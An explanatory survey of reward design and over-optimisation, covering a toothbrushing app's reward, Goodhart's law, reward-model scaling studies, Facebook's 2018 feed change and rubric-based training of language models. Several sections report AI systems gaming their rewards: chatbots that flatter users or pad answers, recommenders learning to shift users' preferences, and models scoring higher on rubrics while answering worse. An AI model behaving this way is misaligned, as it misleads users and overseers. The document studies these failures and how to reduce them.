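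Lin, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions*, chose a reward closer to the long-term goal. Their algorithm uses months of step counts and repeated health measurements from a large American research programme to learn which pattern of daily steps is linked to lower risk of heart and metabolic disease. Because it learns from existing records, the link may arise because healthier people walk more.

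### A reward for brushing teeth

The Oralytics app gives the clearest public example of how researchers design such a reward. It works with an electric toothbrush that has sensors, and before each morning and evening brushing it decides whether to send a message, such as feedback or a chance to win a gift for charity. Its intended outcome is less dental disease, which takes far too long to develop for a ten-week study. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, therefore use a proxy, brushing quality:

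quality = min(B − P, 180)

B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P the number of seconds spent pressing too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 10 of them scores 120. Dentists recommend brushing for two minutes. The score is capped at 180, so the algorithm gains nothing by getting people to brush for longer than three minutes.

The team expected that a message would never worsen the brushing that came straight after it, but that too many messages would annoy people until they ignored them. The algorithm is a fairly simple one that learns only the immediate effect of each message, because 140 decisions per person are too few to learn how today's message affects next week. Left to maximise quality alone, it would have little reason to hold back. So the team subtracted a cost from the reward whenever the algorithm sent a message:

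reward = quality − cost

cost = ξ₁ × I(recent quality > 111) × I(recent messages > 0.5) + ξ₂ × I(recent messages > 0.8)

I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Recent quality is an average over the last 14 brushing times, and recent messages is the share of those times at which the user got a message. Both give more weight to recent days. The first part of the cost protects people who already brush well, on the theory that they lose patience sooner. The second part applies to anyone who has had messages about 80% of the time.

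The team tuned ξ₁ and ξ₂ in simulations. With illustrative values of 20 and 30, and a message that would add 15 seconds of good brushing, the formula gives these results.

| Recent quality | Recent messages | Cost of sending | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.4 | 0 | +15 |
| 115 | 0.6 | 20 | −5 |
| 115 | 0.9 | 50 | −35 |
| 80 | 0.6 | 0 | +15 |
| 80 | 0.9 | 30 | −15 |

The algorithm becomes more likely to send a message when it predicts that the last column will be positive. It always leaves some chance of the other choice, so that researchers can later compare sending a message with not sending one.

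Trella and colleagues use this reward only to train the algorithm. They judge it by users' total brushing quality, without subtracting any penalty. The penalty is meant to improve brushing over ten weeks, so a version that earned less reward but led to better brushing would count as better.

The design still depends on guesses about how users would react to messages, because the researchers built their simulations from the brushing records of only 13 people, none of whom had received any messages. Better brushing is also a proxy for healthier teeth, though dentists have good evidence that it leads to them.

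The team settled all this before the trial because they could not easily change it later. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their interventions in advance, and that the algorithm is part of the intervention. If researchers adjusted the algorithm during the trial, nobody else could tell exactly what they had tested.

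The trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. The algorithm updated itself every Sunday using all participants' data, following a procedure the team had set in advance. The team also planned for breakdowns. For example, if the software couldn't produce a schedule of messages, each message would have a 50% chance of being sent.

### What a general feed could borrow

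A video service could copy several of these methods. It could randomise individual decisions, such as whether to play another video automatically after 11 p.m., and ask a sample of users the next morning how they slept. It could penalise its algorithm for each notification it sends. It could also train its ranking on one measure and judge the result by another, as the Oralytics team does.

The cap on brushing time would be harder to copy, although viewing time seems to need one too. Dentists can say that two minutes of brushing is enough, but nobody has an equivalent figure for videos. A company that chose one would be judging how people should spend their free time.

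That judgement is easier to defend in a health trial because participants have agreed to it. IntelliCare's participants signed a consent form for a treatment meant to reduce their symptoms, and the researchers excluded people it would not suit. Someone who opens a video app to watch football hasn't agreed to treatment, and might reasonably object if the service began adjusting her feed to improve her mood. Her interests may also differ from the company's, which would lose a user if she recovered and deleted the app, while a clinic would consider that a success.

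A validated scale would help a general feed less than it helps a clinic. Most feed users are more like The Toolbox's participants, who had no particular illness to treat and whose wellbeing did not measurably change. Even with a scale that suits healthy users, such as the WHO-5, a company would need evidence that its near-term outcome, such as a good night's sleep after a shorter session, leads to better scores months later. Micro-randomised trials can't provide that evidence on their own, so the company would also need to compare large groups of users over a long period.

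## How a learned reward model is over-optimised

Survey answers, return visits and seconds of brushing are proxies for the intended outcome, and a good night's sleep after a shorter session would be one too. A recommender has only a reward model's predictions of these proxies. When it picks the highest-scoring item from thousands of candidates, it tends to pick one that the model has overrated, because an overestimate can move an item to the top.

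Two errors make up the difference between an item's score and its effect on the user:

score − intended outcome = specification error + estimation error

Specification error is the gap between the intended outcome and the measure used for it. Estimation error is the gap between that measure and the reward model's prediction of it. Suppose a video service is meant to benefit a user, and its developers measure benefit by her rating of each video and train a model to predict her ratings. The numbers below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

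| Video | Benefit to her | Rating she would give | Predicted rating | Specification error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery lesson | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Quiz that flatters her | 4 | 8 | 5 | +4 | −3 |
| Clip from a new craze | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | +6 |

The estimation errors average zero, so the model is not biased overall. The service still shows her the craze clip, which ranks first only because the model overrates it by 6 points. More ratings can remove estimation error but not specification error. If the company collects enough to predict ratings perfectly, the service will show her the quiz instead, which gives her a benefit of 4 when the lesson would have given her 7.

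### A shortfall without a fall

On the platform described earlier, predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' survey answers. If scores and true values both follow bell curves (strictly, are jointly normal) with that correlation, the highest-scoring of 100 videos will, on average, score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but its true value will be only about 0.5 standard deviations above.

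Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for a score that equals the true value plus unrelated, normally distributed error:

expected value = average value + (score − average score) × Var(value) / [Var(value) + Var(error)]

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. A correlation of 0.2 means that the error has 24 times the variance of the value, so the fraction is 1/25. If true values have a standard deviation of 1 point, scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 100 scores is 12.5 points above average, of which 0.5 points come from true value and 12 from error.

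Choosing from more videos makes the disappointment larger.

| Videos to choose from | Winner's score, in standard deviations above average | Winner's true value, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 |

The gap between the two columns grows from 1.2 to 3.1, but the true value keeps rising. Under these assumptions, optimising harder helps less and less but never does harm.

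The platform's figure of 0.2 accounts only for error in predicting survey answers. If those answers had a correlation of 0.5 with wellbeing, and the predictions held no other information about wellbeing, the correlation between prediction and wellbeing would be 0.1. Choosing the video with the highest prediction out of 100 would then improve wellbeing by only 0.25 standard deviations. Perfect predictions of the same survey would raise that to 1.25, while a perfect survey with the same poor predictions would raise it to 0.5. On these numbers, the company would gain more by improving its predictions than its survey.

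### A clip that begs for a good rating

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which the true value does fall. The example is about a chatbot's answers, but it works equally well with three videos. Each video's true value is the chance that a viewer will be glad to have watched it. The score weights true value at 0.6 and a spurious feature, how insistently the presenter asks for a good rating, at 0.4.

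| Video | Share of views at the start | True value | Begging | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodwork lesson | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Travel clip | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Clip that begs for ratings | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The average true value at the start is 0.743. The system then shifts views towards higher scores by this rule:

new share ∝ starting share × exp(score / λ)

Gans's rule comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots on people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting model, because without it the model may exploit the reward model's weaknesses. In Gans's rule, λ is the strength of that penalty, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

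| Optimisation | Views of the lesson | Views of the begging clip | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| λ = 0.1 | 77% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| λ = 0.035 | 92% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| λ = 0.01 | 77% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| λ = 0.005 | 31% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| λ approaching 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Moderate optimisation helps, because it mostly replaces the travel clip with the lesson. Further optimisation can raise the score only by showing the begging clip, and the average true value falls to 0.4. The average score rises in every row, so a team that watches only the score has no reason to stop optimising.

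Before optimisation, the correlation between score and true value across all views is about 0.88, far higher than the 0.2 in the bell-curve example, so the proxy would have looked very good in a check on ordinary traffic. But the correlation depends almost entirely on the two common videos, and full optimisation ends up selecting the rare one.

The begging clip's high score could come from either error. If viewers really give better ratings when a presenter pleads for them, the error is in the survey, and more answers will reinforce the model's high scores for pleading. If the model has wrongly inferred this pattern from a handful of clips, a few hundred more answers about begging videos should correct it.

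### Goodhart's law and the conditions for a fall

Both examples illustrate Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Gao and colleagues use a later classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in which the bell-curve example is "regressional", because the selected items' values fall back towards the average. The begging clip is "extremal", because the proxy fails at extreme scores that were rare beforehand.

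Whether the true value falls depends on the items with the highest scores. In the bell-curve example, a higher score means a better video on average, even at the highest scores. Among Gans's three videos, true value rises from 0.6 to 0.9 as the score goes from 0.48 to 0.62, then drops to 0.4 at a score of 0.64.

The relation between error and value matters more than the size of the error. If an item's error is unrelated to its value, choosing by score can't do worse on average than choosing at random, however large the errors are. It can do worse only if some items are both bad and heavily overrated. People who make videos can supply such items, since those with nothing useful to offer have the most reason to beg viewers for a favourable response.

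The reward model must also have failed to learn how bad these items are, which is more likely if they were rare in its training data. And the system must search through enough items to find them. If it drew 10 of Gans's videos at random and showed the one with the highest score, it would find a begging clip 18% of the time, and the average true value of the video shown would be 0.81. With 200 draws, it would find one 98% of the time, and the average would be 0.41.

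### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

To observe over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true value of outputs throughout training, and asking people for that many judgements is expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced people with a large reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used these scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for checking.

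They then optimised the language model's answers against each small reward model in two ways. One was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both cases the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a statistical measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it began. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

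best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how soon it turns down. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and is back to zero at d = 5. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers. Many recommenders choose from a comparable number of candidates, though nobody should read these particular numbers as a limit for feeds.

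The researchers chose these formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000, which is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, since with fewer than that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped considerably, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, and its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence. A penalty for drift did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked like stopping early. Gao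 and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

These experiments contain only estimation error, because the gold model is defined as the truth and so cannot be the wrong measure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out another source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between people's labels and what they actually want. A company that trained on survey answers would face both estimation error and this mismatch.

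Optimising a proxy also does not always make the true reward fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) created many small artificial tasks, such as moving around a grid, and gave each a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That percentage depends on which tasks and proxies the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate for recommenders. They also found that the problem was less severe when the system gave less weight to later rewards.

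### What later work confirmed and revised

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons, the improvement in true reward grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of K and log M)

The derivation resembles the best-of-100 example. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and nobody has any information about the rest. If true values follow a bell curve, even someone who knew which of those 2M answers was best could expect it to be at most about √(2 × log 2M) standard deviations above average. This ceiling is 3.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by less than 40%. The full formula also reduces M when many of the compared answers would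 not suit a given request.

The theory assumes that every answer's value is independent, so a reward model can't use ratings of some answers to predict the value of others. In reality, a model that has ratings of 50 cookery videos can make a reasonable guess about the next one. Aouad and colleagues therefore needed to test their formula on trained reward models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results and fitted better than the alternatives, including when the researchers added noise to the preferences.

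This confirms the early part of Gao's curve, in which the true reward rises with the square root of the divergence. It also shows that the useful amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so a company with ten times as many survey answers can safely optimise only a little harder. Like the earlier study, this one used a reward model as the judge, so it also leaves out specification error.

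Aouad and colleagues report that researchers have found the same rise and fall with methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Kuaishou's EASQ adapts such a method to survey answers, so its design does not rule out over-optimisation. Li and colleagues found that ranking improved and then worsened as they gave the survey more weight, which is consistent with over-optimisation, though they did not test for it.

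*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence from chatbots, whose typical faults include giving long-winded answers and agreeing with whatever the user believes. It proposes that such faults arise because developers compress many human values into one number, which gives the same score to outputs that people would value very differently. Strong optimisation then finds whichever of those outputs is easiest to produce. This plausibly unifies the findings, but it is still a hypothesis. A value function also compresses many aims into one number, so the same reasoning would apply to feeds.

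### Attributes that the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a theory of specification error, in which a system's objective includes some of the things people care about and omits others. In one example, the designer of a content recommender cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. To represent the limits on users' attention and screen space, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100.

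Wellbeing is hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the service starts with a chronological feed that is strong on the other two attributes. The numbers below follow from their formula, assuming that no amount can fall below zero and that the system treats the attributes within each pair equally.

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Proxy | Total value |
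|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Total value rises at first because the chronological feed neglected revenue and engagement. It peaks when all four are equal, then falls below its starting level, even though the objective contains nothing harmful and the system measures it perfectly. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by about 0.1 while total value falls by nearly 2.

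Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute its score omits is at its minimum. If wellbeing were omitted and still above its minimum, the system could trade some of it for a little more revenue and raise its score, so it would not have settled. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the minimum is low enough, provided that no attribute can be pushed to an extreme while total value stays above a given level.

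The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that every gain in the proxy can come at the expense of something it omits. This holds for a fixed amount of screen space, but some changes improve several things at once, such as removing a misleading headline that annoys readers and drives them away. The second is that the system optimises the proxy to the limit, but companies change their formulas, test them and sometimes reverse the changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, a person who regularly updates the proxy as conditions change can keep gaining from the system.

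An objective can also go wrong by including too much, such as a reward for a step towards the goal as well as for the goal itself. Suppose a language app is meant to get people through an exam, and it earns 20 points when a user passes and 1 point for each day she practises. After passing, she has no use for the app for 100 days. Getting her through the exam therefore earns about 0.2 points a day, while keeping her practising forever earns 1 point a day. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a theorem about an abstract task with the same structure, in which even a small reward for the intermediate step leads the best-scoring policy to stay at that step and never reach the goal.

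The short-term outcomes of health apps risk being over-optimised if developers reward them without limit. Retention carries the same risk if a company values return visits as a step towards users' wellbeing.

### When a recommender changes its own data

In the gold-model experiments, the model used to score results stays the same however far optimisation goes, whereas a recommender's choices affect both the data it learns from and the people it serves.

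Retraining on fresh data should reduce the extremal part of the problem but not the ordinary shortfall. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplified assumptions, if developers collect new judgements and retrain the reward model k times during optimisation, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. Recommenders retrain constantly. If one overestimates how long people will watch a clip, it shows the clip to many people, records how soon they leave, and corrects the mistake.

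Underestimates last longer, because the system stops showing the item. The campaign of bedtime reminders probably raised late-night viewing by correcting such mistakes.

Errors in predicted survey answers take far longer to correct than errors in predicted watch time. Kuaishou gets less than one satisfaction answer per 10,000 views, so a clip that the model overrates could reach 10,000 people before anyone told the company it was bad. By then the company would have plenty of data on the clip's watch time. Switching from a plentiful proxy to a better one with less data reduces specification error but increases estimation error. A company that does this should optimise the new proxy less strongly, at least until it has more answers.

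Retraining does not correct specification error. If viewers give flattery good ratings, each new round of data will favour flattery again. Wang and colleagues warn of a related problem in chatbots, where the model and its evaluator adapt to each other and may end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

### When a recommender changes its users

A system can raise a predicted click rate by finding videos that suit the user, or by changing the user until she clicks on the videos it has. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans call the second strategy user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021).

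Suppose a user clicks on half of the moderate political clips she sees. She clicks on only 30% of partisan clips at first, but each one she sees raises that rate by 5 percentage points, up to 80%. Over five recommendations, moderate clips would get 2.5 clicks on average and partisan clips 2.0. Over twenty, moderate clips would get 10 and partisan clips about 13. A system that maximises the next click will therefore show her moderate clips, while one that maximises clicks over twenty recommendations will show her partisan clips and make her more partisan, although nobody has told it to and it may contain no concept of partisanship.

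Kasirzadeh and Evans formalise the strategy with causal diagrams, which show how a recommendation can influence a user's later preferences and, through them, later rewards. They then simulated a recommender that suggested media to artificial users with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action. The algorithm learned to make recommendations that shifted the users' preferences. This shows that an ordinary algorithm can find the strategy when it is available, but not how common such opportunities are among real people, because the researchers decided how the artificial users would respond.

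Field experiments support only part of the argument. The week-long experiment with hostile posts on X suggests that a feed can change its readers slightly, and the bedtime campaign suggests that a live recommender can learn from an intervention in ways that increase use. Neither tested whether a recommender had learned to change people because doing so raised its score. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to one of two rankings, one that maximises immediate reward and one that maximises long-term reward. After some months, it would ask both groups to rate the same videos, including many that neither ranking would normally show them.

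The risk grows the further ahead a system plans. Ranking by the next click may change people by accident, but the system isn't rewarded for changing them. A system rewarded for return visits and later activity, as at Netflix and Pinterest, can also be rewarded for changing people, to a degree that depends on its design. Netflix, for example, decided against full reinforcement learning, which probably limits the opportunity for tampering.

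Tampering is also better described as an error in specification than as a mistake in prediction. The system may correctly predict that the user will click, and she may honestly report that she enjoys the partisan clips she now prefers. The error is that "what she wants" is defined without a date. If the company counts only her preferences after a year of using the feed, tampering will look like success. But if it counts only the preferences she started with, it will ignore the value of a love of opera that she acquired from the feed and is glad to have.

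## Does fixing the target first reduce over-optimisation?

One precaution against over-optimisation is to choose the intended effect and its measure before training, and not to change either in response to results. Fixing the target can mean four different things.

Suppose a video service wants its users to sleep better. Its directors can announce that aim. Its engineers can describe a good late-night video, for example as short and without a cliffhanger ending, and reward the system for showing videos that fit. Before a test begins, its researchers can register that they will judge the new feed by users' answers about sleep. The engineers can also train a model to predict those answers and then stop updating it.

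| What the company fixes | What this can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The intended effect, by naming it | Nothing directly, though staff can now notice specification error | Both errors in the score |
| The criteria that the reward scores | Specification error, if the criteria cover what matters | Whatever the criteria omit, and mistakes in judging whether a video meets them |
| The outcome that decides whether the system worked, by registering it | Selective reporting of results | Both errors in the score, though their combined effect becomes visible |
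| The reward model, by freezing it | Shifts in the score that come from retraining | Both errors, which the system can go on exploiting |

Of these steps, only better criteria can make the reward match better sleep more closely. The others help people notice a problem or compare results over time.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed is a useful test of whether naming an aim reduces over-optimisation. Mark Zuckerberg said the change was meant to strengthen bonds between users and improve their wellbeing. The Wall Street Journal (2021), which examined the overhaul using internal company documents, reported that Facebook wanted people to interact more with friends and family and spend less time passively consuming professional content, which research suggested was bad for their mental health.

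The proxy was a measure called "meaningful social interactions". According to KEYT, an American broadcaster, it gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and accounted for the relationship between the people involved. Reshares also counted. This measure went well beyond the research, because evidence that passive viewing is harmful does not show that commenting is good for people. A quarrel under a political post can also produce more comments than congratulations on a new baby.

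Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) reports that Facebook's researchers later found publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, which brought comments and reactions. The researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained in an email that a post that had people arguing about race did well while articles on self-care and animals struggled. He had a commercial interest in the ranking, but his complaint matches the researchers' findings.

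CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) concludes from the Journal's report that the change did nothing for users' wellbeing. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about posts. A memo calling the feed "an angrier place" does not compare the wellbeing of users with and without the new ranking, and journalists chose which memos to quote.

Facebook defended the change and blamed partisan divisions on history (Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). Facebook may well be right about the divisions, but its defence doesn't address the finding that publishers had changed what they posted to suit the new ranking.

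Facebook had another reason for the change. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that users were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017, and that the company quickly came up with the new measure in response. An internal research note of November 2019 found that the measure had helped with this problem. If the aim was engagement, the points were a good measure and the change worked, but they were a poor measure of wellbeing.

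Wellbeing may never have been the main target, so the case is not a clean test. It shows that a company can name an intended effect, build a reward that barely represents it, and still report success. Naming wellbeing mainly gave staff and critics a standard to cite when they objected.

### Rewards made of written criteria

The closest experimental evidence on fixing criteria in advance comes from language models. For each question in the training set, a person or another language model writes a list of criteria, called a rubric, and gives each a weight. During training, a judge model reads every answer and marks each criterion as met (s = 1) or not (s = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

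reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. The rubric gives 3 points for explaining when to go to hospital, 1 for mentioning fluids and 1 for explaining how to take a temperature. An answer that covers only fluids and taking a temperature earns 2 of the 5 points, a score of 0.4. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common.

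A rubric is easier to inspect than an ordinary reward model because developers can read every criterion and see which ones an answer met. But it is still a proxy, and language models over-optimise it too, which researchers in this field usually call reward hacking.

### Accuracy among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, asked which mistakes in a reward do the most damage. Their theory uses the same rule as Gans's example of the begging clip, in which a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. They assume that answers' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the faulty reward gives out the same scores but attaches some of them to the wrong answers. If v(u) is the true value of the answer with score u, the average after optimisation is:

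average true value = ∫ v(u) exp(u / λ) du ÷ ∫ exp(u / λ) du

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.1, the factor exp(u / λ) is about 148 times as large at a score of 1 as at 0.5, so mistakes among high-scoring answers count for far more. The next table applies the formula to two faulty rewards, one that reverses the ranking of the worse half of answers and one that reverses the ranking of the better half.

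| Optimisation | Correct reward | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Both faulty rewards misrank half the answers. Under strong optimisation, mistakes among poor answers stop mattering, but mistakes among good answers eventually cancel almost all the benefit.

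Criteria therefore need to separate excellent answers from merely good ones, which is hard to do without having seen examples of either. To address this, Zhang and colleagues first have GPT-4.1 write a rubric from the question alone. A pool of answers from other models is scored with that rubric, then GPT-4.1 compares the top two and adds or refines criteria to capture the difference. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about recommending urgent imaging.

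They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on each version of the rubrics and compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. HealthBench is a medical benchmark with criteria that physicians wrote.

| Answers used to refine the criteria | Win rate, health | HealthBench score | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
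| One pair from an excellent model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Four pairs from an excellent model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Four pairs from several excellent models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

With the original criteria, performance peaked early in a long training run and then fell quickly. With the most refined criteria, it stayed high much longer but eventually fell too. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and determined the win rates, so those rates are weak evidence of what patients need. The HealthBench scores, which are a more independent check, also rose.

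These results favour criteria that developers write before training but after they have studied excellent outputs. Developers of a video service, for example, would compare the best candidates for the top of a feed, because a rule that only separates clickbait from everything else can't rank two honest documentaries.

### More content, no fewer faults

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a rubric reward can go wrong. The judge may credit an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, which resembles estimation error, or the rubric may omit something that matters, which is specification error.

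The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three leading models from different companies, which was not used in training, checked the results. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured what share the whole panel rejected.

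| Training judge | Medical, at first | Medical, at the end | Science, at first | Science, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% | 65% | 63% | 75% |
| Strong | 15–21% throughout | No upward trend | 19–28% throughout | No upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Many of the judge's errors were simple. For instance, if a criterion required two things, the judge often accepted an answer that had only one.

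The strong judge fixed much of this but exposed the faults in the rubrics. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical rubrics to compare answers, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without the rubrics. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

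About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The share of these criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For criteria that penalised faults, which carried under 9% of the weight, the share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric writer can list ten facts that an answer should include, but not every way it could be misleading or long-winded.

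Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria. They also had only one training run for each setting, and their judges were models, not patients or doctors. Still, the experiment shows that developers can write the target down in advance, judge it accurately, and end up with answers that the same judges rate as worse.

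### Three ways to repair the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes over-optimisation more to summing the scores for each criterion than to the criteria themselves. In a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing the one piece of advice that matters by meeting several easy criteria. The paper's method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also specifies a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points.

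Suppose a rubric has three criteria of equal weight. A model's answers give the right advice about hospital 20% of the time, and each of two routine reminders 50% of the time. In a weighted sum, raising any rate by 40 percentage points adds 0.133 to the average reward, so improving the hospital advice adds no more reward than improving an easier reminder. Now suppose the three criteria form one group, so that an answer is rewarded only if it meets all of them. If they are independent, the average reward starts at 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Improving a reminder by 40 points then adds 0.04, while improving the hospital advice by the same amount adds 0.10.

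The researchers tested this on a four-billion-parameter model. "Coverage" is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether an answer gets the main decision right.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
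| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the weighted sum, the model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Grouping the criteria, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, but even with ProRubric, appropriateness ended well below its starting level. Points still add up across groups, so longer answers still score higher.

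The paper also offers a check that needs no training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. Engineers could do the same with a feed by adding "Agree or disagree?" to 300 posts and measuring how far they rise in the ranking.

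*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria and the sum but ignores a random 30% to 50% of each question's criteria at every training step. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. The method scores all the answers being compared on the same reduced list, and the final evaluation uses the full list.

They scored models of up to eight billion parameters every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge. On science questions, the largest model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 67.5% with the full rubric and had fallen by 21.5 points after 600 steps. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8% and fell by 16.4 points. On medical questions, dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. Dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because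 too little of the rubric remained. The method slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Most settings had only one training run.

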